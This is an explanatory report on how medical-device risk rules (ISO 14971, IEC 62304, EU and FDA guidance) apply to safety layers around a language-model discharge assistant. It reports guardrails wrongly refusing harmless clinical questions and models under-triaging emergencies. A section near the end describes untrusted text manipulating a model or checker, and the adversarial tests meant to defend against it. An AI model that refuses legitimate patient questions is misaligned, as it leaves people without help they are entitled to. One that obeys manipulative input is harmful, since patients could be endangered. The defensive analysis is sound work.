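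ISO 14971 distinguishes a hazard from a hazardous situation, in which someone is exposed to the hazard. The manufacturer traces the sequence of events from the hazard to the hazardous situation and on to the harm, then estimates the risk by combining the probability of the harm with its severity. It then chooses controls and verifies that each is in place and that each is effective. According to *Risk control in the third edition of ISO 14971*, from the British standards body BSI, if the manufacturer still finds the residual risk unacceptable, it must consider more controls. If none is practicable, it may weigh the device's benefits against the risk. If the benefits do not outweigh the risk, it has to modify the device, restrict the intended use or abandon development.

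The manufacturer must also judge the residual risks together. The discharge assistant's risks from missed clots, missed infections and wrong doses might each be acceptable while its overall risk is not.

### Where each layer falls in the order of preference

Manufacturers must apply risk controls in the order of priority set by Annex I, which is the same in ISO 14971. They must first eliminate or reduce risks through safe design and manufacture. For risks they cannot eliminate, they then add protective measures, including alarms. Finally, they provide users with information, such as warnings and training. BSI's examples of safe design include a single-use device that physically cannot be reused. Its examples of protective measures include covers against electric shock and lead aprons against radiation.

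BSI describes inherently safe design as ensuring that a hazardous situation cannot occur. Most safety layers do not meet that test, because the model can still draft a dangerous reply, which the layer is then meant to block. The table applies the order to the layers of a product like the discharge assistant.

| Layer | Place in the order | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Menu that offers no symptom questions | Safe design | The model never receives such a question |
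| Scope limit that judges free text | Protective measure | It can misread a message |
| Approved leaflet, shown word for word | Safe design against invented advice | The model selects the text but does not write it |
| Approved passages given to the model | Design that reduces the risk | The model can still misstate them |
| Input filter or output checker | Protective measure | It stands between the model and the patient, like a cover |
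| Fixed dose rules | Protective measure | They stop a wrong dose after the model has drafted it |
| Handoff to a nurse | Protective measure | It works like an alarm and needs someone to respond |
| Disclaimer or advice on when to call an ambulance | Information for users | It depends on the patient reading and acting |
| Audit log | None by itself | It helps people investigate harm afterwards |

Some of these placements are debatable. An instruction in the model's prompt is part of the design, but the models that Weissman and colleagues tested did not reliably follow such instructions, so a manufacturer could hardly call one inherently safe. Handoff could become inherently safe design if the software sent every message about a symptom to the nurse and the model answered only the rest.

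That last option will probably come up in any review of the discharge assistant. Since the law puts design first, a notified body can ask why the model answers questions about swollen calves at all. The company needs a reason based on benefit, for example that patients would otherwise wait until morning for an answer. A low miss rate for the checker would not be enough, because the checker is a protective measure and the question is about design.

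EU law also requires manufacturers to reduce risks "as far as possible", which Annex I defines as the furthest reduction possible without adversely affecting the benefit-risk ratio. The definition doesn't mention cost. According to BSI's *ISO 14971:2019 Risk Management for Medical Devices*, this means adding controls until they bring no further reduction or start to worsen the ratio. A European manufacturer therefore cannot stop at one checker merely because the residual risk falls in the acceptable part of its risk chart. It has to show that a second checker would not reduce the risk further or would worsen the benefit-risk ratio.

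### A risk-file entry for the swollen calf

The manufacturer keeps its analysis in a risk management file, where a reviewer can trace each hazard to its controls and residual risk. An entry for the hazard in the discharge example might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Intended use | Answering adults' questions about recovery in the weeks after discharge |
| Foreseeable misuse | Patient consults the assistant instead of calling emergency services |
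| Hazard | Reassuring reply to a message that describes an emergency |
| Sequence of events | Patient reports a swollen, warm calf; checker finds no emergency; model replies that swelling is normal after a knee operation; patient believes it |
| Hazardous situation | Patient with an untreated clot stays at home |
| Harm and severity | Clot travels to the lungs; death or lasting injury |
| Risk before control | 100 harms per million conversations |
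| Safe design considered | Nurse answers all symptom questions; rejected because patients would get no answer overnight |
| Protective measures | Symptom checker, with handoff to the nurse |
| Information for users | List of emergency symptoms above the message box |
| Proof that the control is in place | Test showing that no message can bypass the checker |
| Proof that the control is effective | Checker's miss rate on emergencies that this model answers unsafely |
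| Residual risk | 10 harms per million, or 50 if model and checker tend to fail on the same messages |
| Hazards from the control | Over-refusal, delay, needless referral, alert burden, false confidence |

The reason for rejecting the safer design is weak if the checker escalates messages to a nurse who is also off duty overnight. The company would need an on-call nurse for those messages, or an automatic reply telling those patients to seek emergency care.

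The risk figures are calculated from invented probabilities. Suppose 1% of conversations involve an emergency, and the model would answer 5% of those unsafely. The checker misses 10% of the messages that would get an unsafe reply, and 20% of patients who receive such a reply are harmed. One million conversations would then result in 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 10 harms.

| Per million conversations | No checker | Checker misses 10% | Checker misses 50% |
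|---|---|---|---|
| Emergencies | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Emergencies the model would answer unsafely | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Unsafe replies that reach the patient | 500 | 50 | 250 |
| Patients harmed | 100 | 10 | 50 |

Published tests suggest that the model's error rate may be higher than 5%. In July 2026, Xiao, Liao and colleagues put patients' respiratory questions to three consumer models (*Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, 2026). On the 50 questions that called for immediate emergency care, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended too little urgency in 8% of answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 16% and Grok 4.1 in 22%. With those rates in the chain, the residual risk rises from 10 harms to 16, 32 and 44. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% represents only four answers, so its true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 19%.

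Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found a much higher rate. OpenAI's consumer health tool under-triaged in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies, or 52%, though all 64 came from four written cases covering two conditions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the same four cases through six other models. The under-triage rate was 17% with the original exam-style prompt, which demanded a letter from A to D, and 50% when the models answered in ordinary prose. Every "failure" in prose was a recommendation to see a doctor the same day instead of going to the emergency department immediately, and many of the prose answers told patients to escalate if a further check went badly. A company that relied on the exam-style test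 could therefore underestimate the probability of under-triage by a factor of about three for a product that replies in prose. It would also have to decide whether same-day advice counts as unsafe for a suspected clot.

The 20% is even harder to support. A systematic review, *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, found no reports of serious adverse events attributable to AI triage, but its under-triage figures come from sets of 126 to 877 assessments, which are too small to reveal a rate of 10 harms per million. Delegates at a workshop described in MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* noted that even a low error rate can put many patients at risk at scale. At the residual rate in the first scenario, a discharge assistant with five million conversations a year would harm 50 people annually.

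### When the model and the checker fail on the same messages

The estimate of 10 harms assumes that the checker misses 10% of the emergencies that the model would answer unsafely. A test is more likely to measure the miss rate across all emergencies, and the two rates can differ widely. Suppose the checker misses 1,000 of the 10,000 emergencies, and the model would answer 500 of the 10,000 unsafely. If the two kinds of failure are unrelated, the checker misses about 50 of those 500. If messages that are hard for the model are also hard for the checker, it might miss 250, and its overall miss rate would still be 10%. In the worst case it misses all 500 and prevents none of this harm. The same test result is therefore compatible with anything from no harms to 100 per million.

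The model and its checker will probably get some of the same cases wrong. ChatGPT Health made no under-triage errors in 128 responses to textbook emergencies such as stroke and anaphylaxis. Its errors were in asthma and a complication of diabetes, where the urgency depended on how the illness was developing. A checker that looks for textbook phrases would probably be weak on these cases too. Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that when friends or family played down the symptoms, recommendations in borderline cases shifted in 13.3% of responses instead of 3.3%. A patient's remark that her husband thinks it's only bruising could mislead both the model and a language-model checker.

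A checker from another company may still share some of the clinical model's errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, against 33% for random guessing. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it shared the error, and an unsafe reply would get past an output checker in the same way. These results do not give a conditional miss rate, because they measure agreement only on questions that both models got wrong.

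Newer evidence is more encouraging. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) compared three leading models as checkers of research and coding work, and found that their sets of errors overlapped by only 16% and 21% on average. It compared checkers only with each other and included no medical replies. If a checker missed a fifth of the discharge assistant's unsafe replies, the chain would give 20 harms per million, much better than 50 but double the figure that assumes independence.

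A checker built on a different principle from the language model may share fewer of its failures. In a small British comparison, *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, the rule-based NHS 111 symptom checker did not send a patient with acute glaucoma to the emergency department, while ChatGPT and Gemini did. Both language models overstated the urgency of a kidney infection that NHS 111 classified correctly. Five emergency cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they illustrate why a company might pair a language model with fixed rules.

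The model's own confidence is a poor basis for a safety layer. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots' confidence ratings were high in all 23 cases where they under-triaged an emergency. A layer that escalated only low-confidence replies would have released all of them.

For the risk file, the company needs to know how its checker performs on messages that its own base model answers badly. The checker's performance on these messages can change when the supplier updates the base model, even if the checker stays the same.

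### Hazards the layer creates

ISO 14971 requires the manufacturer to check that its risk controls introduce no new risks and do not affect existing ones. A safety layer that blocks, diverts or escalates messages can do both, so each effect needs its own entry in the risk management file.

Delay could be the most serious for the discharge assistant. The symptom checker acts before the model, so it also diverts emergencies that the model would have answered correctly and at once. With a 10% miss rate, it sends 9,000 emergencies per million conversations to the nurse. Suppose 5% of those patients wait too long for her, and the delay harms 20% of them, the same share that an unsafe reply would harm. The delay then harms 90 people. Another 10 are harmed among the emergencies the checker misses, so the total is 100, the same as expected without a checker. An immediate automatic message telling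 the patient to seek emergency care would reduce this risk, though patients don't always act on such advice. In one study in the systematic review, 53% of patients whom the software had classed as emergencies made no emergency department visit within 48 hours.

Over-refusal leaves legitimate patient questions unanswered. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three off-the-shelf guardrails on 1,000 harmless clinical questions and found that they wrongly blocked 3.8%, 5.3% and 7.4% of them. At those rates, between about 38,000 and 73,000 of the 990,000 harmless conversations in the chain would be blocked. The guardrails often just blocked the question instead of directing the person to safe help. A patient who asks how to take her blood thinner and gets a refusal may skip the dose and develop a clot, which is a harm the checker is meant to find.

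If the layer escalates such questions instead of blocking them, staff have to review them. At a false alarm rate of 5%, the nurse would receive 49,500 harmless cases along with the 9,000 real emergencies. Working through them all could add to the delay.

Needless referrals shift the burden to the patient and the hospital. The AI triage tools in the systematic review advised more urgent care than necessary in 8% to 29% of cases. In one study, 60% of the people who received such advice intended to follow it. For someone recovering from a knee operation, following it could mean a painful journey, hours of waiting and an unnecessary scan.

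A safety layer can give patients and staff false confidence. If the hospital advertises that the assistant checks for emergencies, patients may take the absence of a warning as an all-clear. ChatGPT Health has a banner that offers crisis support, and Ramaswamy and colleagues tested it with the case of a man who had thought about taking an overdose. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms, and in none of 16 when the message also included normal test results. Staff may also come to rely on the layer. Delegates at the MHRA workshop described a "reliance bias paradox", in which clinicians stop checking software because it has been accurate so far. How well human reviewers catch errors is a question for clinical validation.

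Making a checker more sensitive usually produces more false alarms, so reducing the hazard that the layer controls tends to increase these other hazards. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured this trade-off for language models that looked for flaws in written reasoning. The models found 31% of omissions with a general prompt and 79% with a prompt that listed types of error, both at a false alarm rate of 20%. A prompt aimed at omissions found 90%, but the false alarm rate rose to 50%. The texts weren't clinical replies, but a reply that calls a swollen calf normal and never mentions clots is also an omission, and 90% is the detection rate used in the chain. At a 50% false alarm rate, the discharge assistant would escalate 495,000 harmless conversations out of every million conversations. At that point, a further gain in detection would probably worsen the balance of benefit and risk, and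 the EU duty to reduce the risk of missed emergencies would go no further.

### Does a language model have a stable intended use?

Everything in the risk file depends on the device's intended use. Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt argue in *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* that a language model's intended use isn't stable enough for the usual sequence. They call that sequence "forward-walking" because the manufacturer first defines the use, then estimates, controls and monitors the risks.

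In their example, family doctors upload a chest X-ray and patient notes to a tool intended for referring patients aged 40 to 85 with suspected lung cancer. One doctor asks it for a report on possible cancer. Another asks it to rule out a lung abscess, and the model answers, so the prompt has given the device a use that its manufacturer never assessed.

Risk is hard to estimate for a clinical language model. If the model sometimes invents symptoms that are not in the notes, the manufacturer cannot say how probable this is across everything doctors might ask, so it has to rank the error by severity alone. Assuming the worst case makes the whole device look unacceptable, but assuming a milder one may mean accepting a serious risk. Further training corrects the errors that human reviewers notice, but it can leave subtler inventions in place and introduce the reviewers' own biases. After sale,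 it is also harder to tell a malfunction from normal operation than it is for software with a single task.

Onitiu and colleagues propose that manufacturers work backward, first exploring what the model can do within a type of task, such as answering questions, and then deriving the intended use from the results. Manufacturers would also record which questions the model can handle, how users must phrase them, the trade-offs of each control, and which errors will persist at scale and need monitoring. The discharge assistant's company, for example, might first run thousands of past patient messages through the model. If the replies were dependable on wound care but not on breathlessness, the company would write the intended use to reflect that. The researchers present this as a complement to the EU process, which would keep all its stages.

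A manufacturer could reply that a layer limiting the model to a narrow scope solves the problem more simply. Regulators assess the finished device, so abilities that the layer keeps from users should not matter, and many ordinary devices can do more than their makers intend. Delegates at the MHRA workshop considered disclaimers insufficient and favoured layers that restrict responses to predefined uses, although their views are not MHRA policy. Onitiu and colleagues themselves list restricting a model's scope among the useful methods.

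The reply works fairly well for the X-ray tool, because software can check the patient's age exactly and could reject most requests about abscesses. It works less well for the discharge assistant. A scope layer controls which questions the model may answer, but the question about the calf is well within scope, and the danger is that the model answers it wrongly. The model's answers can also change from one day to another. When Xiao and colleagues repeated their questions days later, the clinical content stayed consistent for 94% of questions with the best model and 85% with the worst.

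A scope layer cannot control what patients write, either. Some will report chest pain to an assistant meant for wound care, so the manufacturer still has to analyse that hazard and provide a handoff. Delegates at the workshop also worried that strict guardrails could drive users to general-purpose chatbots without such limits. They recommended that unregulated models stop giving medical advice, but a device manufacturer cannot make that happen.

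The manufacturer's reply is convincing only if the layer restricts the answers as well as the questions. If the assistant could only choose among 40 answers written by nurses, the manufacturer could list the ways each might be wrong for a given patient, and the forward sequence would work much as it does for other software. But the assistant could no longer tailor its explanations to the patient's situation, which is presumably what the manufacturer wanted a language model to do.

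For an assistant that writes its own replies, the backward approach is the better way to find hazards, and neither ISO 14971 nor EU law prevents it. Annex I already describes risk management as a continuous, iterative process. Manufacturers can do more than rank errors by severity, so the argument about estimation goes too far if it implies otherwise. "Hallucination" is too broad a category for a useful probability, but a company can estimate how often its assistant reassures someone with an emergency, as long as it reports a range and tests replies in the form that patients will see. It may not be able to explore a bought-in model thoroughly, so Onitiu and colleagues call for new documentation requirements for the developers who supply such models.

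## Software engineering evidence for the layer and the bought-in model

The risk file for the discharge assistant lists the symptom checker as the control that stops the assistant from reassuring a patient with a clot. The manufacturer has to show that it built and tested the checker in a disciplined way, and that it knows enough about the base model to use that model in a medical device. Most manufacturers do this by following IEC 62304, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the life cycle of medical device software. The current text dates from 2006, with an amendment from 2015.

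IEC 62304 is voluntary. IntuitionLabs' *IEC 62304 Edition 2* (2026) reports that FDA recognises the amended text. According to the Johner Institute, a German consultancy, the EU has not yet harmonised that text under the Medical Device Regulation, but the text represents the state of the art, which the regulation requires software developers to follow. Compliance provides only part of the evidence needed, because IEC's *Amendment 1* (2015) excludes validation and final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software.

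### Tracing a hazard to a test

When software serves as a risk control, IEC 62304 requires the manufacturer to include the control in the software requirements, verify it, and keep a trace from each hazardous situation to a test result. For the swollen calf, the trace might look like this.

| Link in the trace | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situation | Patient with an untreated clot stays at home |
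| Software component | Base model that drafts the reply |
| Cause within the software | Model describes swelling in one calf as normal after surgery |
| Risk control | Symptom checker sends the message to the nurse before the model receives it |
| Requirement | Checker escalates at least 98% of the clot messages in a fixed test set |
| Verification | Test report, with the versions of the checker and the test set |

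One control can cover several causes. Team-NB (2015), the association of European notified bodies, warns in its answers to questions about the 2006 text that adding a separate control for every cause can make software more complex and so less safe. The checker could therefore cover clots, infections and bleeding, though the company would want separate test results for each.

Team-NB also advises writing requirements that testing can show are met or not met. "The checker recognises emergencies" is too vague to test. A requirement to catch every emergency is precise, but a checker that judges free text will miss some and so fail it. The company therefore has to state, before it sees the results, the rate at which the checker must catch emergencies and the set of messages used to test it.

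### Why the standard assumes that software fails

IEC 62304 has three safety classes, which determine how much work the manufacturer must do and document. The Johner Institute summarises them as class A, where no injury is possible; class B, where no serious injury is possible; and class C, where death or serious injury is possible. For class A, the manufacturer must produce software requirements, system tests and a release record, among other things. Class B adds the architecture and verification of the software's parts, and class C adds a detailed design. Software counts as class C until the manufacturer classifies it.

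The standard requires the manufacturer to assign the class as if the probability of software failure were 1, because engineers have no agreed method for estimating it. Unlike wear in a part, a software fault is present from the start and causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise.

The discharge assistant's risk file estimated that 10 patients would be harmed per million conversations. If both the model and the checker always fail, that number rises to 2,000, which is 20% of the 10,000 patients with emergencies. Better test results for the checker can't lower the class, because assigning it assumes that both always fail. According to the Johner Institute, manufacturers tend to overlook that this assumption applies only to assigning the class. The measured miss rate still belongs in the risk file.

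A control outside the software can lower the software's safety class. The 2006 text of IEC 62304 counted only hardware controls, such as a mechanical stop. According to LDRA's *IEC 62304 Technical Briefing*, the 2015 amendment replaced that rule with a decision tree that considers any effective control external to the software. The Johner Institute's examples are a second, independent software system on its own hardware and a person who checks values before anyone acts on them. A component that monitors another component in the same software system is a legitimate risk control, but it does not lower the class.

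| Arrangement in the discharge assistant | Could it lower the class of the software that drafts replies? |
|---|---|
| Symptom checker in the same software system | No |
| Checker as an independent system on its own hardware | Yes, if the company shows that it works |
| Nurse who approves every reply | Yes, probably with usability tests of how well she catches errors |
| Nurse who sees only what the checker escalates | Not if the checker is in the same system, because she never sees the cases it misses |

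Moving the checker to its own hardware might let the discharge assistant's drafting software drop to class B, but the checker would still need the full class C file. Software that implements a risk control takes its class from the harm it controls. Team-NB applied this rule to a protective system that monitors a class C control system, and concluded that the protective system is also class C, even if it would probably never cause a death itself.

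The Johner Institute considers most arguments over class B or C a waste of time and recommends developing all device software to class C. It calls the standard "the lower limit of non-professionalism". That recommendation seems right for a language model product, because the detailed design of the ordinary code around the model takes little work compared with everything else the company has to prove.

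IEC is still drafting a second edition of IEC 62304. In July 2026 the Johner Institute reported that the committee had worked through almost 1,500 comments on its first draft and was preparing another. The institute expected a final draft in 2028 and publication perhaps in 2029. According to IntuitionLabs, the draft replaces the three classes with two levels and proposes the higher level for any software that implements a risk control. A symptom checker would then be in the higher level automatically. The draft covers AI in an annex that adds no mandatory requirements. A manufacturer cannot claim conformity to a draft, so the 2015 text still applies.

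### Keeping the layer separate from the model

Components of one system can have different classes if the manufacturer shows they are sufficiently separate, but the system as a whole takes the highest class among them. Separation matters for a safety layer whatever its class, because a fault elsewhere in the product could otherwise disable it.

Team-NB describes three kinds of separation: physical, such as separate processors; logical, such as separate memory; and functional, such as a "wrapper" that prevents the product from using unwanted features of a third-party component. A scope limit does something similar to a base model.

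The manufacturer has to show that the drafting software cannot alter the checker or its data, delay it past the point when it is needed, or corrupt resources the two share. The evidence includes the design, an analysis of how each part could fail, and stress tests. The discharge assistant's company might send thousands of messages at once and confirm that no reply goes out before the checker has finished checking it. It might also cut the connection to the checker and confirm that the assistant withholds its replies and tells patients how to get urgent help.

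A checker could pass all these tests and still share the base model's errors, so evidence of separation can't replace measuring the checker's performance on the messages that the model answers badly. Language models also create a connection between components that nobody had in mind in 2006. An output checker has to read the draft reply, so the model's wording can affect the checker's result even when the two share no memory or hardware.

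### Why a new layer does not lighten the US file

FDA's *Content of Premarket Submissions for Device Software Functions* (2023) recommends which software documents to include in a submission, at either a Basic or an Enhanced level. FDA Law Blog's post on the 2021 draft, *FDA Issues a Draft Guidance for Content of Premarket Submissions*, explains that Enhanced applies when a failure presents a probable risk of death or serious injury, not a purely hypothetical one. In both the draft and the final guidance, the manufacturer judges that risk before counting any risk controls.

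The discharge assistant needs Enhanced documentation because a reassuring reply about a clot could kill a patient. The symptom checker, the dose rules and the nurse don't change the documentation level, but each software layer adds its own requirements, place in the architecture diagram and tests to the file. At the Enhanced level, the submission includes the full protocols and reports for unit and integration tests.

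StarFish Medical, a device design company, notes a tension between the US documentation level and IEC 62304, which assigns its safety class after taking external controls into account. If a nurse approved every reply, the assistant might be class B under IEC 62304 and still need Enhanced documentation in the US. The US level determines which documents a company submits, while the IEC class determines what work it must do.

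### The base model as software of unknown provenance

IEC 62304 uses the term "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP, for a generally available component that was not developed for the medical device, or one that lacks adequate development records. US guidance calls the first kind "off-the-shelf software". A general-purpose language model fits both descriptions. IEC states that a medical device software system cannot itself be SOUP, so a company that adds only a prompt to a bought-in model still has to produce a file for the resulting device.

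Classifying the model as SOUP removes little of the work. Team-NB explains that SOUP needs the same activities as software developed in-house, except for detailed design and coding, and adds duties such as monitoring. The two exceptions suit a language model, because no engineer could write a detailed design for billions of numbers learned from text. The remaining duties are harder to fulfil for a language model than for a database or an operating system.

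| Duty | What the discharge assistant's company can provide | Difficulty with a base model |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the component and its exact version | Supplier, model name, dated version | The supplier may change a hosted model without changing its name |
| Specify the functions and performance needed | Replies in plain English within ten seconds, based on the passages supplied | Patients can ask almost anything |
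| Specify the hardware and software it needs | Cloud service, connection, limits on message length | The supplier runs the servers |
| Analyse how its failure could cause harm | False reassurance, wrong dose, no reply | Nobody has a complete list of ways it can fail |
| Review the defects that the supplier publishes | The supplier's statements of known limitations | These rarely identify individual faults and fixes |
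| Verify that it works in the product | Results on representative messages | The same message can get a different reply next time |
| Plan for updates and withdrawal | Fixed version, notice period, retesting | The supplier decides when to retire a version |

The manufacturer usually can't obtain the training data, the source code or a conventional list of known defects. The missing source code matters least, because reading it would not explain why the model classified a swollen calf as normal. Without the training data, the manufacturer can't tell whether the model was trained on the test questions, or which patient groups the data barely covers.

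IEC 62304 requires manufacturers to evaluate, as a minimum, any defect list that the supplier publishes. This is a weakness in the standard, because a manufacturer whose supplier publishes no list meets the requirement without learning about any defects. A careful manufacturer would compile its own list from its tests and from research. The list could include the finding by Ramaswamy and colleagues that ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases shifted when relatives played down the symptoms.

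For the riskiest uses, FDA's guidance on off-the-shelf software recommends an audit of the developer's methods. A small company has little chance of auditing a leading AI developer, so it has to rely on its contract and its own tests. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists contract terms to review, including version control, audit rights, notice of updates, incident response and contingency plans. In the EU, the AI Act has since August 2025 required providers of general-purpose models to give documentation to companies that build on them and to publish a summary of the training content. The summary is more than US law provides, but a manufacturer can't use it to search the training data for its own test questions.

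Downloading a model and running it on the company's own servers solves the problems of identity and withdrawal, because the company keeps the exact version it tested. The company usually still has no access to the training data. If it trains the model further, it may also lose the SOUP exceptions. Team-NB treats open-source code that a manufacturer has changed as the manufacturer's own software, which would need a detailed design in class C. It is unsettled whether the same applies to a retrained model, and nobody knows what a detailed design for one would contain.

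### The proposed master file for foundation models

FDA's discussion paper suggests a voluntary, confidential master file as one way around the missing information. Developers of foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other companies build products, would file under an existing FDA programme. MedTech Dive reports that the lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared them to the maker of a gel capsule, who may not want to tell drug companies how the capsule is made, although FDA needs to know.

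According to Hall Render, a file could contain:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- supported uses, known limitations and ways the model fails
- results on health benchmarks, including results for subgroups of patients
- built-in guardrails, commitments about updates, and the availability of audit logs

Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use, so each manufacturer would still have to provide evidence for its own device, with its own configuration, users and setting. The discharge assistant's company could cite the supplier's file to answer some of FDA's questions about the base model, but the file would not cover how the symptom checker works with that model.

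It is unclear why a developer would file. Innolitics quotes the paper's reference to a "limited incentive to disclose" and suggests that developers could use openness to attract medical customers. Filing once could also spare a developer from answering the same questions for each customer. These benefits may be too small to matter, because medical devices are a minor market for a general-purpose model, whereas a capsule maker depends on sales to drug companies. A developer whose terms tell users not to rely on the model for clinical decisions might also hesitate to document how it fails at them. A developer would also have to revise the file with each new version of the model, while a capsule's recipe can stay the same for years.

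Confidentiality might persuade a developer to file, but it also limits the file's value for safety. The developer could let FDA's reviewers read the file without showing it to the manufacturer, which writes the hazard analysis and designs the checker. The manufacturer could then remain unaware of a failure that the developer has described to FDA. A published account of the model's clinical failures would be more useful, even if it omitted the architecture.

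### Security evidence for a layer that reads untrusted text

A safety layer has to process text from people the manufacturer doesn't know, such as patients' messages, uploaded letters and retrieved web pages. Any of these may contain wording that changes how a language model behaves, whether or not anyone intended it. A message that manipulated the discharge assistant would mostly endanger its sender, but a corrupted document in the hospital's approved collection could affect every patient whose question retrieves it.

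US law requires makers of internet-connected devices to provide a plan for handling security vulnerabilities and a list of software components, including off-the-shelf ones. The EU regulation requires manufacturers to take information security into account throughout development. Standards and guidance give the details. DIN's *Health software and health IT systems safety, effectiveness and security* (2026) concerns IEC 81001-5-1, which covers security activities over the life of health software. FDA issued its current cybersecurity guidance in February 2026, according to IntuitionLabs.

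These documents apply to connected software in general. FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices adds threats specific to models, and Faegre Drinker's list of them includes corrupted training data, model theft, leaked data and inputs that evade detection. Other items on the list, such as bias and declining performance, are quality problems that can arise without an attacker. A device's component list is less informative for a model than for ordinary software. It can name the base model and its version, but security staff can't look up the model's weaknesses in a database as they would a known software fault.

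The file for the symptom checker would start with a diagram of where untrusted text enters and which components read it. The company would also show that the checker can do little damage if somebody manipulates it. For example, the checker might be able to return only "release", "withhold" or "escalate", with ordinary code carrying out the decision, and be unable to change records or its own settings. Testers who did not build the checker would try to defeat it, and the file would record what they covered, which attacks succeeded and what the company changed.

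The discussion paper suggests a similar test for the whole device. Innolitics reports that one of the paper's ten proposed benchmark elements examines whether a device stays within its scope under hostile or manipulative input and over long conversations. Excessive refusal would also count as a failure, so a company could not pass by making the assistant refuse anything unusual.

### A fixed dose rule and a model-based checker compared

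The discharge assistant's dose rules and an output checker built on a second language model are both software risk controls. Both would be class C if the harm they prevent could be fatal, but their files would be very different.

| Part of the file | Fixed dose rule | Second language model as checker |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Withhold any reply that advises more than 4 g of paracetamol a day | Withhold replies that reassure a patient who may have an emergency, with a maximum miss rate |
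| Design | Code and a table of limits that a pharmacist can read | Prompt, settings and surrounding code; the model itself stays unexplained |
| Third-party components | Drug database, software that extracts the dose | The second model, with every SOUP duty in the earlier table |
| Failure analysis | Wrong limit, wrong unit, wrongly extracted dose | Misread meaning, errors shared with the base model, influence from the text it reads |
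| Verification | Values just below, at and above each limit | A large sample of replies, with repeated runs |
| Security | Rejection of malformed values | Tests with hostile and misleading text |
| Control over changes | The manufacturer changes the rule | The supplier may change the model |

A company could test the rule exhaustively. With 60 drugs and three values around each limit, 180 tests would cover every boundary. No comparable set of tests exists for the model-based checker, because it judges sentences, and patients can phrase a symptom in countless ways. Standards offer little help so far. DIN's *Testing of Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning-enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists IEC 63450, a standard on such testing, as a draft open for comment until September 2026.

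The model-based checker also needs documentation of how it was developed. According to Mondaq, FDA's January 2025 draft guidance would have the submission's software description include information about development data. A company that trained its own classifier could supply this information. A company that bought a second general-purpose model would lack it for both the model that writes the replies and the model that checks them.

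The rule's advantage shrinks if a language model extracts the drug and dose for it, because the company then needs evidence about that model too, and the 180 tests cover only the last step. The rule also can't detect false reassurance, because the danger comes from what a sentence implies. A second model may be the only software that can check for it.

The company can sometimes avoid the problem by changing what the software asks for. Before a patient types anything, the assistant could ask her to tick "yes" or "no" for swelling in one calf, shortness of breath and chest pain. If she ticks any "yes", a fixed rule could refer her to the nurse or tell her to call an ambulance. Innolitics similarly describes UpDoc's cleared product as a conversation around a fixed protocol. The company would have to show that patients understand the questions and answer them honestly, and it would still need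 a checker for symptoms that patients mention only in their messages. But the file for the rule on the most dangerous symptoms would be short enough for a reviewer to check line by line.

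## Bench tests of whether the layer works

The file for the discharge assistant's symptom checker has to state a maximum miss rate and show that the checker stays below it. To measure the miss rate in a bench test, the company runs stored or invented messages through the software while no patient is waiting for an answer, and clinicians decide the right response to each message. FDA's discussion paper calls this benchmarking, which Lenz equates with verification. Lenz equates the clinical confirmation that would follow with validation.

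A single accuracy figure would hide most of what a reviewer needs. The company has to measure:

- the checker's miss rate on messages that the base model answers unsafely
- its false alarm rate on harmless messages
- how both rates vary over repeated runs, in long conversations and between groups of patients
- how the finished device performs with the layer and without it

### Testing with the layer off and on

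Because regulators assess the finished device, a reviewer would look first at results with every layer switched on. Those results can't show what the layer contributed, so the company runs each test message twice, with the layer off and with it on. The relevant miss rate for the risk file is the share of the model's unsafe replies that still reach the user when the layer is on.

*When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, the June 2026 study that supplied false alarm rates for the hazard analysis, contains enough data to calculate this share. Its benchmark has 1,100 requests for dangerous medical information, such as help with poisoning someone. The researchers placed several input filters in front of five models. One filter, OpenAI's moderation service, blocked 506 of the requests, so its miss rate was 54%. The last column of the table gives the number of unsafe replies with the filter divided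 by the number without it.

| Base model | Unsafe replies without the filter | Unsafe replies with the filter | Share of unsafe replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 1.6% | about 100% |
| Med-V1 3B | 11.0% | 9.9% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 20.7% | 18.5% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 38.9% | 22.9% | 59% |
| OpenBioLLM 8B | 61.8% | 34.0% | 55% |

The filter helped Llama, the safest model, the least. Llama already refused almost everything the filter would have blocked, and its roughly 18 unsafe replies were to requests that the filter also let through. A seller could truthfully advertise that this filter stops 46% of dangerous requests, but a company that put it in front of Llama would gain nothing. Five models are too few to establish a rule, but this pattern would be expected if obviously dangerous requests are easy for both the model and the filter to catch.

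The same study compared four filters on the dangerous requests and on 1,000 harmless questions.

| Filter | Dangerous requests missed | Harmless questions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 15 of 1,100 (1.4%) | 74 of 1,000 (7.4%) |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 3B | 37 of 1,100 (3.4%) | 38 of 1,000 (3.8%) |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 56 of 1,100 (5.1%) | 53 of 1,000 (5.3%) |
| OpenAI moderation | 594 of 1,100 (54.0%) | 2 of 1,000 (0.2%) |

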